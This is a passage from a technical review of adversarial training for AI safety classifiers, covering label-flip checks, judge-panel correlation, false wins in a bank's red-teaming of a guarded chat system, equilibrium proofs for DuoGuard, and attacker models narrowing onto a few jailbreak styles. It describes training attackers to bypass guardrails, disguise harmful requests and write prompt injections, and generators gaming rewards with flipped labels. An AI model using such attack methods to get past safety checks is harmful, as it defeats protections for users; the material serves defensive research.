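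This reply depends on how accurate the check is. Suppose a check catches 90% of label flips and passes every hard query. In the example above, flips would fall from 50% to 9% of the apparent errors of a 95% accurate classifier. With a 99% accurate classifier, they would fall from 84% to 34%, which is still too many for a good training set. Training would then push the generator towards the kinds of flip that the check misses.

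A check that only filters the training data protects the classifier but doesn't stop the generator from producing flips. Deng and colleagues use their harmfulness rating both as a filter and in DuoGuard's preference pairs, but the pairs discourage flips less than they might. The rejected variant is normally one that fits its label and that the classifier got right. A misclassified variant whose rating doesn't match its label is rejected only when the seed has no such variant. This should be rare with eight variants per seed and a reasonable classifier, so most pairs train the generator only to find the classifier's errors.

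### What each check misses

Checks differ in the false labels they let through and in the hard queries they throw away.

| Check | False labels it lets through | Hard queries it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a seed of known label | errors in the seed's label, and rewrites that change the request | none |
| Vote of judge models | errors that the judges share | disguises that also fool the judges |
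| Intent-consistency test | errors in the seed's label, and vague rewrites that the judge reads generously | harmful rewrites that depart from the seed |
| Exact matching | text that contains the element but is harmless | altered forms that the matcher does not recognise |
| Cap on the loss | most flips | none if the cap limits the reward, the most confident errors if it removes queries |

Rewriting a seed mainly supplies the intended label and does little to check it, and the seed's label is often in doubt. For *Paved with True Intents*, annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, one of DuoGuard's seed sources, and agreed with the dataset on 72.5% of them. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among the rest (7.0%). Some of the prompts they changed are probably borderline,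 since the comparison merges the annotators' uncertain answers with their definite ones.

*GLiGuard* (2026) reports the same problem in test sets. It examines some of the errors its safety classifier made on five benchmarks and attributes a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. The classifier's developers have an obvious interest in blaming the labels, but this explanation fits the annotators' results.

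A vote adds less information than the number of judges suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would be worth as much is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, this gives 3.5, which matches the reported figure. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Choosing stronger judges may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

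Shared errors are a particular problem here because many safety classifiers are themselves fine-tuned language models. A disguise that fools the classifier may fool the judges too, and their vote would then discard the kind of query the developer most needs. Apple's version of the vote removes a query labelled unsafe whenever the judges fail to identify the harm, but removes one labelled safe only if they contradict the label with enough confidence.

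Relying on a single judge's rating can also bias the labels of borderline queries toward one class. DuoGuard's filter allows a query with the middle harmfulness score of 3 into the training data only as "unsafe", which would encourage false alarms.

The intent-consistency test in *DARWIN* has an advantage over a vote because its judge compares the disguised query with the original. The judge may therefore recognise a harmful request that it would have missed in the disguised version alone. But it can also read the original's meaning into a rewrite that no longer contains it. When *DARWIN* measures attacks on classifiers, it instructs the judge not to do this and to count partial or ambiguous matches as failures.

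For the training data, *DARWIN* uses a different model, Gemma 4, to drop rewrites that change the task or the true label. The paper does not report how many rewrites this filter drops or how often it is wrong. In the attack tests, replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge lowered the success rate against Qwen3Guard on HarmBench only from 99.7% to 99.2%. This suggests that the result does not depend much on the choice of judge, but both judges could be making the same errors.

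Even a low rate of false labels can matter. Each round of *DARWIN* trains the classifier on 225 disguised harmless queries and 25 disguised harmful ones. If 5% of the labels in each group were still false after filtering, the classifier would train on about 11 harmful queries labelled "safe" and 24 labelled "unsafe".

The developer can also cap the loss, which doesn't require a judge. If rewards in the group of four are capped at 1, the harmless query's advantage falls only from +1.71 to +1.53, although query 3's advantage rises from −0.33 to +0.25. A more drastic option is to remove high-loss queries altogether, which would eliminate the harmless query but also any hard query that the classifier gets wrong with the same confidence.

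Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, studied how to tell hard images from mislabeled ones in image classification. They made some images harder to learn and gave others wrong labels, and loss rose in both cases. Only wrong labels increased the distance, measured halfway through training, between the classifier's internal representation of an image and the average representation of all images with the same label. Filtering by this distance and the classifier's accuracy over the course of training removed mislabeled images while keeping hard ones.

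The method might not work on generated queries. It works on images because a mislabelled image looks unlike the others in its assigned class, but a harmless rewrite of a harmful seed may share most of its vocabulary and subject with the harmful queries. A developer could test this on just a few hundred human-labelled queries.

Human labels are useful for testing any of these checks. Apple's researchers found their label flips by reading the queries. A random sample of 100 apparent errors is enough to estimate the share of flips to within about ten percentage points. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. But people also disagree about labels. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses. One marked 161 as harmful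 and the other 103, so they disagreed on at least 58.

### False wins at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia studied false wins, in which an attack earns credit for a success that did not happen. They trained an attacker against a financial-services chat system with guardrails. Most of the study concerns attackers, but one of the targets, a detector of personal information, is a classifier.

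Each round begins with four goals. The attacker, a 21-billion-parameter language model with weakened refusals, writes 12 attacks for each goal. The target system responds to all 48, and a scorer rates each response from 0 to 1 for compliance with the bank's policy. The attacker's reward is 1 minus this score, and a score below 0.25 counts as a break. The trainer removes near-duplicate attacks, compares each remaining attack with others for the same goal, and updates the attacker once. A run lasts 50 rounds, or 2,400 attacks. As the attacker succeeds more often, the goals become less specific, which gives the attacker more freedom.

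A language model judges most policy violations, while simple text matching is enough to detect whether the system has revealed its hidden instructions. Manual checks of early evaluations showed that the rewards overstated the number of real bypasses. An attack could appear to succeed because a guardrail was offline, for example, or because the judge misclassified a refusal. Liu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

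Two rules now prevent failed measurements from earning credit. If the target returns an empty response or the scorer's output is unreadable, the attack gets a compliance score of 1 and therefore no reward. The trainer then leaves that attack out of the update, because a zero would distort the comparison within the group. Suppose six of the 12 attacks fail for technical reasons and the other six all earn 0.1 for weak refusals. If the zeros were included, each of the other six would get an advantage of +0.33 only because the first six had failed. With the zeros left out, the remaining rewards are all equal, so the trainer skips the group.

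The first integrity check applies to the detector of personal information. The attacker has to include a particular value, such as a given phone number, in a text that the detector fails to flag. If the attacker leaves the value out, the detector correctly finds nothing and the attack looks like a success, but the text's correct label has effectively flipped. The live system therefore checks for the exact value and gives no credit if it is missing. Exact matching also rejects altered values that a reader could still recover, so the researchers compared other ways to verify that the value is present.

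Balanced accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on texts that contain the value and on texts that do not:

| Verifier | 800 texts from the attacker | 1,200 texts adapted from a public set | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 97.3% | 98.3% | 180 ms |
| Opus 4.8 | 96.8% | 98.1% | 3,600 ms |
| Image transcription and matching | 88.0% | 94.3% | 320 ms |

Jev, from the company TypeSafe, is a decision model, which returns a judgement without writing out an answer. It is only slightly more accurate than Opus, a general language model. Assuming half the attacker's texts contained the value, Jev makes about four fewer errors in 800. Its main advantage is speed, since it is 20 times faster than Opus.

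The second check gives the judge the attack's goal and success criterion, so that it denies credit for other failures. For example, a response that reveals a customer's phone number is a failure of the system, but not a success for an attack with an unrelated goal. For a generator, the closest equivalent is a query that is harmful in a different way from its seed. The label "unsafe" would still be correct, but a classifier with separate categories of harm, like DuoGuard's, would learn the wrong category for that query.

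The judge can still make mistakes, so the researchers compared three possible replacements with Opus's recorded judgements. They tested Laya, an open model with 421 million parameters, before and after training it on Opus's labels. They used CLM-8B, a larger open model, as released. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen break above a randomly chosen non-break.

| Model | AUC | Agreement with Opus | Precision | Recall |
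|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.974 | 80.3% | 98.9% | 66.5% |
| Laya, before training | 0.596 | 52.7% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
| Laya, after training | 0.971 | 92.3% | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| CLM-8B | 0.746 | 69.3% | 66.8% | 90.0% |

Laya's much higher rate of agreement with Opus doesn't show that it is more accurate than Jev, because the two were apparently tested on samples with different shares of breaks. The published rates imply that about 57% of the responses were breaks in the tests of Jev and CLM-8B, but only about 21% in the tests of Laya. On a sample with 21% breaks, a model that never reported a break would agree with Opus 79% of the time. If Jev kept the same error rates on such a sample, its agreement would be about 92%, about the same as Laya's. The almost identical AUCs also suggest that the two models are about equally good at detecting breaks.

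Agreement with Opus is also the wrong target when Opus is mistaken. Liu and colleagues therefore collected 274 breaks for which Opus's explanation suggested it had credited the wrong goal. One of the researchers reviewed each case and confirmed that the attack had not achieved its goal. Jev rejected 223 of the 274 (81.4%).

This shows that the judge awards some false wins, but not how common they are, because the researchers picked out suspicious cases. The set contains no genuine breaks, so a judge that rejected everything would score 100%. Jev is strict in general, and rejected about a third of the breaks Opus had credited in the main comparison. It rejected the known false wins at more than twice that rate, which suggests some ability to tell false wins from genuine breaks. The researchers report no results on these cases for CLM-8B or for Laya, which may have learned Opus's mistakes along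 with its labels.

A decision model's errors may not be independent of a language model's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev with language models at scoring against a rubric and found that the language models also made nearly all of Jev's confident errors. A second decision model showed a similar pattern. Scoring against a rubric is a different task from judging attacks, but the result weakens the case for replacing Opus with Jev to get independent errors.

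The comparison of judges used recorded responses from one financial-services setting. Liu and colleagues have not yet trained an attacker using any of the new judges, so the judges' effect on the attacks it learns is unknown. They also did not retrain the guardrails on the attacks.

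## The argument that the two models reach an equilibrium

Every round of the loop changes both the generator and the classifier, so they might never settle. Deng and colleagues prove that an idealised version of DuoGuard's two models reaches an equilibrium. But the proof requires a KL penalty far stronger than the one they used in training, and the classifier can be poor at the equilibrium the models reach.

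### The minimax objective and the theorem

In the idealised game, the classifier C can choose any probability for each label of every possible text, and the generator π can choose any probability for each text it might write from a seed. The two compete over a single quantity:

min over C, max over π of F(π, C) = E[ −log C(L | v) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the classifier's average loss on the generator's variants. The penalty depends only on the generator, so it doesn't affect the classifier's best response. The game is zero-sum.

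A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, π* and C*, from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone:

F(π, C*) ≤ F(π*, C*) ≤ F(π*, C) for every π and C

According to the theorem, this game has an equilibrium, and the two models converge to it if β is suitably chosen and each model plays its exact best response to the other in every round.

An equilibrium exists by von Neumann's minimax theorem, which requires F to be concave in the generator's strategy (a mixture of two strategies scores at least the average of their scores) and convex in the classifier's strategy (a mixture scores at most the average). F is concave in the generator's strategy because the average loss is linear in the generator's probabilities and subtracting the KL term from it gives a concave function. F is convex in the classifier's strategy because the negative logarithm is convex in the classifier's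 probabilities. Deng and colleagues also assume that the number of possible texts is finite and that the classifier gives every label a probability of at least γ, which keeps the loss finite.

### The generator's best response

With the classifier's loss as the reward, the exact solution behind DPO becomes

π(v) = π_ref(v) · C(L | v)^(−1/β) / Z

A small β makes the generator strongly favour texts whose intended label the classifier finds unlikely. Suppose that the generator knows three kinds of attack, that all the labels are true, and that the classifier treats every query of one kind alike:

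| Kind of attack | Share in reference model | Probability of correct label | Best share at β = 10 | At β = 1 | At β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 60% | 0.99 | 58.8% | 42.1% | 1.0% |
| Fictional scenes | 30% | 0.90 | 29.7% | 23.2% | 0.7% |
| Indirect wording | 10% | 0.20 | 11.5% | 34.7% | 98.3% |

At β = 1, for example, the weights are 0.6/0.99, 0.3/0.90 and 0.1/0.20, or about 0.61, 0.33 and 0.50. The share of indirect wording is then 0.50/1.44, about 35%. At β = 0.25, each probability is raised to the power −4, and the share of indirect wording is almost 100%. At DuoGuard's value of 0.01, the other two kinds would have a combined share of about 10⁻⁶⁵.

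A generator that writes only one kind of attack may therefore have solved its problem correctly. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that, in reinforcement learning generally, the ideal distribution is itself concentrated when the penalty is weak, so better optimisation doesn't help. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every output that the reference model can write keeps a probability above zero. But a probability above zero can still be so small, for example 10⁻⁶⁵, that no developer would ever see the query.

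Real networks may do worse than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when rewards are pass-or-fail and the model cannot represent the ideal distribution, a small β pushes the model towards ever fewer of the valid outputs. This is a qualitative argument, not a measured result.

Resetting the reference model after every round, as in the iterative version of GRPO, acts like lowering β. If the classifier stayed the same, four rounds at β = 1 would bring the generator to 98% indirect wording, just as one round at β = 0.25 does.

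### How strong the penalty has to be

The classifier's best response is simpler. It gives each label a probability equal to the fraction of that text's occurrences that have that intended label. If the generator writes a text as "unsafe" three times as often as it writes it as "safe", the classifier should give "unsafe" a probability of 0.75.

To prove convergence, Deng and colleagues show that two successive rounds of best responses form a contraction, a map that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated rounds therefore converge to the same point from any start. At that point each model is the best response to the other, so the point is the Nash equilibrium.

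The example shows why the equilibrium argument requires a strong penalty. Suppose the classifier learns to catch indirect wording, and its probability of labelling such queries correctly rises from 0.20 to 0.99. With a weak penalty (β = 0.25), the generator's optimal share of indirect wording drops from 98.3% to 8.8%. With a strong penalty (β = 10), it drops only from 11.5% to 10.0%. A change in the classifier can therefore cause a large swing in the generator when the penalty is weak, and differences may grow from round to round.

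In the paper's appendix, the condition for a contraction is

4 / (δ · β · α · γ^(1 + 1/β)) < 1

Here γ is the floor on the classifier's probabilities and δ is a lower bound on the constant Z, which is never below 1. The problem is α, a lower bound on the generator's overall probability of writing each possible text. These probabilities add up to 1, so α is at most 1 divided by the number of possible texts.

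Deng and colleagues note that a large enough β satisfies the condition, but they do not work out how large. In a toy language with only 1,000 possible texts, a floor of 0.01 and δ = 1, β has to be above roughly 400,000. The highest possible reward is −log 0.01, or 4.6, so at that β training could change the relative probability of two texts by at most about 0.001%. The proof guarantees convergence only for a generator that hardly moves from the reference model, but Deng and colleagues trained theirs with a β of 0.01.

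Part of the huge figure comes from a loose step in the proof, which replaces the reference model's probability for each text with 1. Keeping that probability in the formula removes the dependence on the number of texts in the best case, where the reference model gives every text the same probability. Even then, β would have to be about 400, and the generator could change relative probabilities by only about 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so DuoGuard's models might still reach an equilibrium with a weak penalty, but this proof gives no reason to expect it.

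### Networks, samples and partial updates

The objective is concave in one model's probabilities and convex in the other's, but training changes the models' weights. *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (2023) calls such games hidden, because the players act on the well-behaved game only indirectly, through variables such as network weights. The structure of the underlying game does not by itself guarantee that training the weights will converge. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, note that updating both players at once by simple gradient steps can diverge even when each player is a two-layer network.

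They also prove that the two networks converge to an approximate equilibrium with high probability if they take turns, start from suitable random weights and are wide enough. But the proof covers only two-layer networks, and the required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples. It also requires the term joining the two networks in the objective to be linear in each network's output, whereas DuoGuard's term contains a logarithm. A theorem of this kind would be useful for DuoGuard, but this one is far from covering language models.

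Training also falls short of exact best responses, in several ways:

- The formula reweights every text, while the generator learns only from texts it has sampled. An attack kind with a share of 10% is missing from 43% of groups of eight variants, and one with a share of 0.1% is missing from 99%.
- The equivalence between DPO and the formula assumes that the pairs follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the classifier gives two variants' intended labels probabilities of 0.60 and 0.90, the first should win 60% of the time. DuoGuard makes no pair from them, since the classifier got both right.
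- The classifier should respond to everything the generator currently writes. DuoGuard's classifier trains on the seeds and on accumulated errors.
- DuoGuard ran for two rounds, which is a single application of the contraction.

Training might not reach an equilibrium even if each model responded exactly to the other. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier and an adversary that can shift each numerical feature of the input by a limited amount. Suppose a feature averages +0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, and the adversary can shift it by 0.5. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary moves the averages to −0.3 and +0.3, so the retrained classifier gives it a negative weight. The adversary then moves the averages from their original values to +0.7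 and −0.7, and retraining makes the weight positive again.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the classifier can go on like this without ever converging, even though both players respond perfectly. The game does have an equilibrium, in which the classifier ignores all such features and is robust. The existence of a good equilibrium is therefore no evidence that alternating training will find it. The result does not show that DuoGuard would cycle, because the adversary in this game has no KL penalty and alters numbers instead of writing text.

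The theorem is still modestly useful. It shows that the two objectives are compatible with a stable outcome, and it identifies the KL penalty as what steadies the generator. A developer whose generator switches between kinds of attack from round to round therefore has a reason to try a larger β.

### How an equilibrium can contain a poor classifier

Deng and colleagues interpret equilibrium to mean that the classifier detects all possible harmful inputs as well as it can. This interpretation depends on the intended labels being correct. The proof holds even if they are wrong, because the classifier's best response reproduces them either way.

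If every intended label were true, the game would be almost trivial. Each text would come with only its correct label, so a classifier that responded exactly would be perfect after one round, apart from the floor on its probabilities. All texts would then earn the generator the same reward, and the penalty would return it to the reference model. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption of exact responses, which implies that training can teach the classifier the right label for every possible text.

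False labels change the equilibrium, as in a game with three texts: a plainly harmful request, a plainly harmless request, and a harmless question about a dangerous subject. Half the seeds are safe and half are unsafe. Whichever label it is asked for, the reference model writes the harmless question 10% of the time and otherwise writes the request that matches the label. The question appears equally often with each label, so the classifier's best response is to classify the two requests correctly but give the question a 0.5 probability of being unsafe.

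The question now earns the generator a reward of 0.69, and the plain texts earn nothing. The generator's best response is to write the question 18% of the time at β = 1, 64% at β = 0.25 and practically 100% at β = 0.01. The question still comes equally often with each label, so neither model can do better by changing alone, and this is a Nash equilibrium. At β = 0.01, the generator writes almost nothing but a harmless question, with a false label half of the time, and the classifier does no better than chance on it.

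The objective weights each text by how often the generator writes it, so a kind of attack it almost never writes barely affects the classifier's score. The classifier can therefore be badly wrong about that kind of attack and still score extremely close to the best possible.

### Two-player training of chat models

Two studies of attackers trained against chat models make similar arguments. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sets up a zero-sum game in which the attacker tries to lower the safety score of the chat model's answers and earns a bonus for prompts unlike its earlier ones. The gap to equilibrium is the total that the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. The paper proves that this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

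That guarantee holds for the average of the policies from all rounds, provided each round is optimised exactly. Zheng and colleagues instead use the last version of each model in their experiments. They also point out that the guarantee is the same with or without a term that rewards variety, although without one the attacker converges to a single prompt. On successful attacks from ToxicChat, the attack success rate was 24.1% for a chat model trained in the ordinary way, 21.9% after the two-player game, and 14.4% when the attacker was also rewarded for variety.

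*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* introduced AdvGame, which is not zero-sum, in December 2025. In a zero-sum game, the attacker succeeds whenever the chat model answers badly, so it can win by making the model produce gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker if the chat model complies when the seed is harmful, or deflects the request when the seed is harmless. The attacker therefore has to make the chat model mistake one kind of request for the other. The gibberish problem does not apply to DuoGuard's zero-sum objective, because a classifier can answer only "safe" or "unsafe".

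The paper argues that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium, but only for policies that can assign any probability to any text. Under that assumption, the chat model's best answer to each prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it, so the chat model's best strategy is the same whatever the attacker does. In the argument, the ideal chat model's answer can also depend on whether the original seed was harmful. The real model sees only the attacker's rewording and has to infer whether the seed was harmful, which is the problem a safety classifier is meant to solve.

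The case for training the attacker is therefore empirical. When the chat model was trained against an attacker that had learned only to produce the right format, 16.6% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it, compared with 8.5% when the attacker kept learning. On HarmBench the difference was much smaller, 5.1% against 4.7%. Averaging had a larger effect. AdvGame normally generates its training text with running averages of the two models' weights. When the current models generated the text instead, the rates rose to 49.5% on WildJailbreak and 19.9% on HarmBench. Zheng and colleagues' guarantee also depends on averaging, though of policies rather than weights.

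## How the generator narrows to a few kinds of attack

A generator can earn more and more reward while its queries become less useful as training data. One way this happens is degeneration, in which the queries stop being meaningful text, like the rows of symbols that Apple's generator produced. Anyone who reads a handful of queries will notice this. Another is narrowing, in which the queries remain meaningful but cover few kinds of attack. This is harder to spot because each query may look like a good attack on its own. The experiments that measure narrowing closely all train attackers against chat models or agents.

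### Measures of variety

Token entropy measures how widely the generator spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If those tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which developers usually average over all the tokens in a text. It takes very little computation, but it doesn't distinguish new attacks from new wordings of the same attack. For example, a generator that always writes the same 30-token attack, but chooses among four equally likely synonyms at ten places, has an average entropy of 10 × log 4 / 30 = 0.46. A generator that uses its first token to choose among 20 equally likely 30-token attacks, then writes the chosen one word for word, has an average of only log 20 / 30 = 0.10, although it covers 20 attacks instead of one. Entropy is also an unreliable sign of degeneration, because degenerate text can have very low entropy, as when the generator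 repeats one word, or high entropy, as when it writes random symbols.

A more common measure is the average distance between embeddings, the vectors that a separate model computes from each text. These vectors mostly reflect the topic. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) compared pairs of attack prompts and found an average similarity of 0.72 when both the harmful request and the attack strategy were the same. Changing the strategy lowered it only to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. A generator that applies one trick to many topics can therefore look diverse. Comparing only queries from the same seed removes the effect of topic, but the measure still changes little when the strategy changes.

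Embedding distance can also be high when the prompts cover few topics. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found this with several trained attackers in *Active Attacks*, so they sorted prompts into a safety classifier's categories of harm and measured how often two prompts fell into different categories. This measures variety of harm but not of method, so an attacker that used a single disguise for every category would score very well. Counting strategies measures variety of method, but it requires a list of strategies and usually a language model to assign prompts to them. A fixed list leaves out strategies that nobody has described yet, and a broad label can hide that all the attacks under it have become alike.

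The most important measure of variety depends on what the generator receives. DuoGuard's generator has to rewrite a given seed, so it can't easily abandon a topic and is more likely to narrow its methods. Apple's generator wrote from two fixed instructions, so it could narrow both its topics and its methods.

### Three runs that lost more than a third of their diversity

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked how the attacker's range of attacks narrowed in three training runs with different random seeds. For each update, a 14-billion-parameter attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful requests, a small chat model answered, and HarmBench's classifier judged whether the answer was harmful. The reward was pass-or-fail. After every two GRPO updates of the attacker, Tava used DPO to train the chat model to refuse attacks that had worked. Each run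 had 24 attacker updates and 12 chat model updates.

To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other requests after every update. With d(b, u) for the average embedding distance between the attacks on request b after update u, the diversity retained is

D(u) = Σ d(b, u) / Σ d(b, 0)

where both sums run over the requests. A value of 1 means that the attacks on each request are as spread out as the untrained attacker's, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone.

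The three runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded against the original chat model rose from between 0% and 4% to between 58% and 85%. The attackers had not degenerated, since no more than 2.9% of the test attacks were ever invalid. Tava had set rules in advance for stopping a run, for example if more than 20% of the attacks were invalid three times in a row.

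In two of the runs, diversity rose before it fell, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 within two updates. None of the runs met Tava's full criterion for reduced diversity until the last of three scheduled checks. A developer who measured diversity only early in training could easily conclude there was no problem.

Part of the decline comes from a shift in strategy. Attacks that present the request as fiction or as a hypothetical made up 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. But this shift can't explain all of the decline. In the third run, four families of strategy each still accounted for 17% to 32% of successes at the end, yet that run lost as much diversity as the others. The similarities between attacks reported by Song and colleagues also suggest that going from all different strategies to a single one would reduce the distance between attacks on the same request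 by only 19% to 29%. For Tava's attackers, the distance fell by 37% to 39%. The comparison is rough because the embedding models differ, but the attacks probably also became more alike within each strategy.

Length explains some of the remaining loss of diversity. The attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer attacks were more alike even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the runs retained 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 of their diversity. The uncertainty intervals for these figures stay below 1 but extend above 0.75. Tava decided to stop training after seeing all three runs fall below 0.75, which makes the final results look somewhat more certain than they are.

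### Six possible causes

In the follow-up study, Tava looked for the cause by comparing three new runs. One updated the chat model as before, another kept it frozen, and the last updated it but halved the attacker's learning rate.

| | Chat model updated | Chat model frozen | Updated, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retained at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
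| Attacks that succeed at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that succeed at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner when the chat model was frozen than when it was updated, falling below 0.75 at iteration 10 instead of 16, but the two runs ended close together. Updating the chat model therefore seems to delay narrowing without preventing it. This is evidence against the explanation that the attacker narrows because the chat model learns to refuse old attacks, which may leave fewer kinds that work. However, the comparison tests only weak adaptation, since each update took about 12 optimisation steps and the attacker's success rate in training kept rising or held steady. A classifier retrained from scratch in every round might have a larger effect.

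Some attacks may work better than others regardless of training. Tava matched each attack to the most similar attack on the same request from the previous iteration. Over the first 12 iterations, attacks whose match had succeeded were themselves successful 13 to 14 percentage points more often than those whose match had failed. This held in all three runs, and updating the chat model made no clear difference. Attacks that began with the most common four words also did better than the rest, by 5 to 16 points. The cause is unknown. It could be a weakness in the chat model or, because nobody checked the judge's verdicts by hand, a bias in the judge.

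Training on the reward may amplify any advantage that some kinds of attack already have. Successful attacks were closer together than attacks overall in all 72 updates of the earlier runs, and from the first iteration of the new runs. This fits the explanation, but Tava did not measure whether an update made particular attacks more likely. In the earlier runs, a family's share of the successes only weakly predicted its growth in the next iteration, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.15.

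Each update used at most 512 attacks, drawn at random from more than a thousand with a nonzero advantage. Tava rules out this cap as a cause of the narrowing because the selected attacks were as diverse as the full set.

A few very large updates could narrow the attacker to a few kinds of attack. The frozen run had the largest update, at iteration 2, which may have caused it to start narrowing earlier. But the run with half the learning rate had only small updates and still lost 30% of its diversity. Its final score was better probably in part because it learned more slowly, since its attacks were also less successful. At success rates between 40% and 60%, it retained less diversity than the run with the full learning rate.

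Adjusting the measure for length raised the final scores by 0.05 to 0.14, which removes about half of the decline in the half-rate run but much less in the others. Overlap in three-word phrases hardly changed, but this is uninformative because the attacks shared almost none to begin with. The measure of spread relies on only one embedding model, and another might give a different figure.

The main limitation is that each setup was run only once. The updated and frozen runs had identical settings until after iteration 2, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16 at that point. The gap at iteration 12 is larger, and the frozen run was also well below the three earlier runs, which had retained 0.70 to 0.76 by then. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that freezing the chat model does not prevent narrowing, and weaker evidence that it speeds narrowing up. Tava also planned only the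 first 12 iterations in advance, so the convergence by iteration 24 is an exploratory result.

### Why a reward for success alone favours narrowing

If the reward depends only on success, the generator gets the same reward for the hundredth copy of an attack as for the first example of a new one. Even a small difference in success rates can then determine which attacks it keeps producing. Late in Tava's run with an updated chat model, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and other attacks 52%. In a toy model with these rates, each update multiplies the weight of a kind of attack by e raised to its success rate. If the more successful kind starts with a 10% share, it has 55% after 24 updates and 93% after 48. The other kind is then down to 7%, although more than half of its attacks work.

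GRPO's comparison within groups strengthens this effect once one kind of attack dominates. If 85% of a group has the common opening, the group's average success rate is about 60.5%. An attack of another kind, with its 52% chance of success, then has an expected advantage of about −0.17. Tava recorded average advantages between −0.12 and −0.18 for such attacks as the common opening took over. So the update makes useful attacks less likely because they succeed slightly less often than the common kind. By the last four iterations, more than 80% of the attacks in both the updated and frozen runs started with a single opening.

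Better optimisation would not solve this, since the exact optimum is itself concentrated when the KL penalty is weak.

This narrowing harms the classifier by leaving gaps in its training data. The classifier may learn little more from a thousand variants of one disguise than from fifty, and it learns nothing about disguises the generator has stopped writing. If most of the new unsafe queries share an opening, the classifier may also learn to flag that opening, even in harmless fiction or hypothetical questions.

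Experiments on chat models suggest that narrowing can make attacks less useful as training data, even when they succeed more often. Yun and colleagues trained attackers against a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, then used 1,024 prompts from each attacker to teach nine other chat models to refuse. They tested these nine models on attacks from all their methods. On six of them, prompts from an attacker trained with REINFORCE gave a weaker defence than prompts from an attacker that had only seen a few examples.

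### The dispute over the KL penalty

The KL penalty is a standard protection against degeneration, useful because a reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) note in *Stable-GFlowNet* that a safety classifier may give gibberish a harmfulness score of 0.2 or 0.3. When they trained attackers on such scores alone, the attackers converged on gibberish and found no successful attacks. Yun and colleagues include the penalty in their objective to keep prompts natural and comprehensible.

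Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, argue that the penalty also holds an attacker back. Their attacker writes prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a language model processes for someone else. They split the penalty into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the attacker's entropy, so the −H(π) term encourages variety. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the attacker writes text that is unlikely under the reference model. The reference model is a general-purpose language model that produces few effective attacks, so this term discourages the attacker from finding new ones.

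The cross-entropy can outweigh the entropy. Suppose the reference model writes plain requests 98% of the time and disguised ones the other 2%. An attacker that wrote equal numbers of each would have the highest possible entropy, 0.69, but a cross-entropy of 1.97, so its penalty would be 1.27. An attacker that wrote only plain requests would have zero entropy but a penalty of 0.02.

Yin and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with an entropy bonus. If the bonus were constant, the attacker's output would degenerate when successes are rare, because the attacker could earn the most reward by choosing tokens at random. They apply the bonus only when entropy falls below 0.5, and make it up to ten times as strong when few attacks succeed. They also give extra weight to rare successes.

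Against one hardened chat model, ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty had an average attack success rate of 5% over 13 benchmarks. The full method, which has no KL penalty, reached 87%. Without the entropy bonus, it reached only 9%, which suggests that removing the penalty did little by itself and that the bonus made the difference. With the bonus but without extra weight on successes, it reached 57%. These figures don't measure variety, and an attacker can keep its entropy high by rewording one attack. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that an adaptive entropy bonus increased diversity only slightly and was hard to tune.

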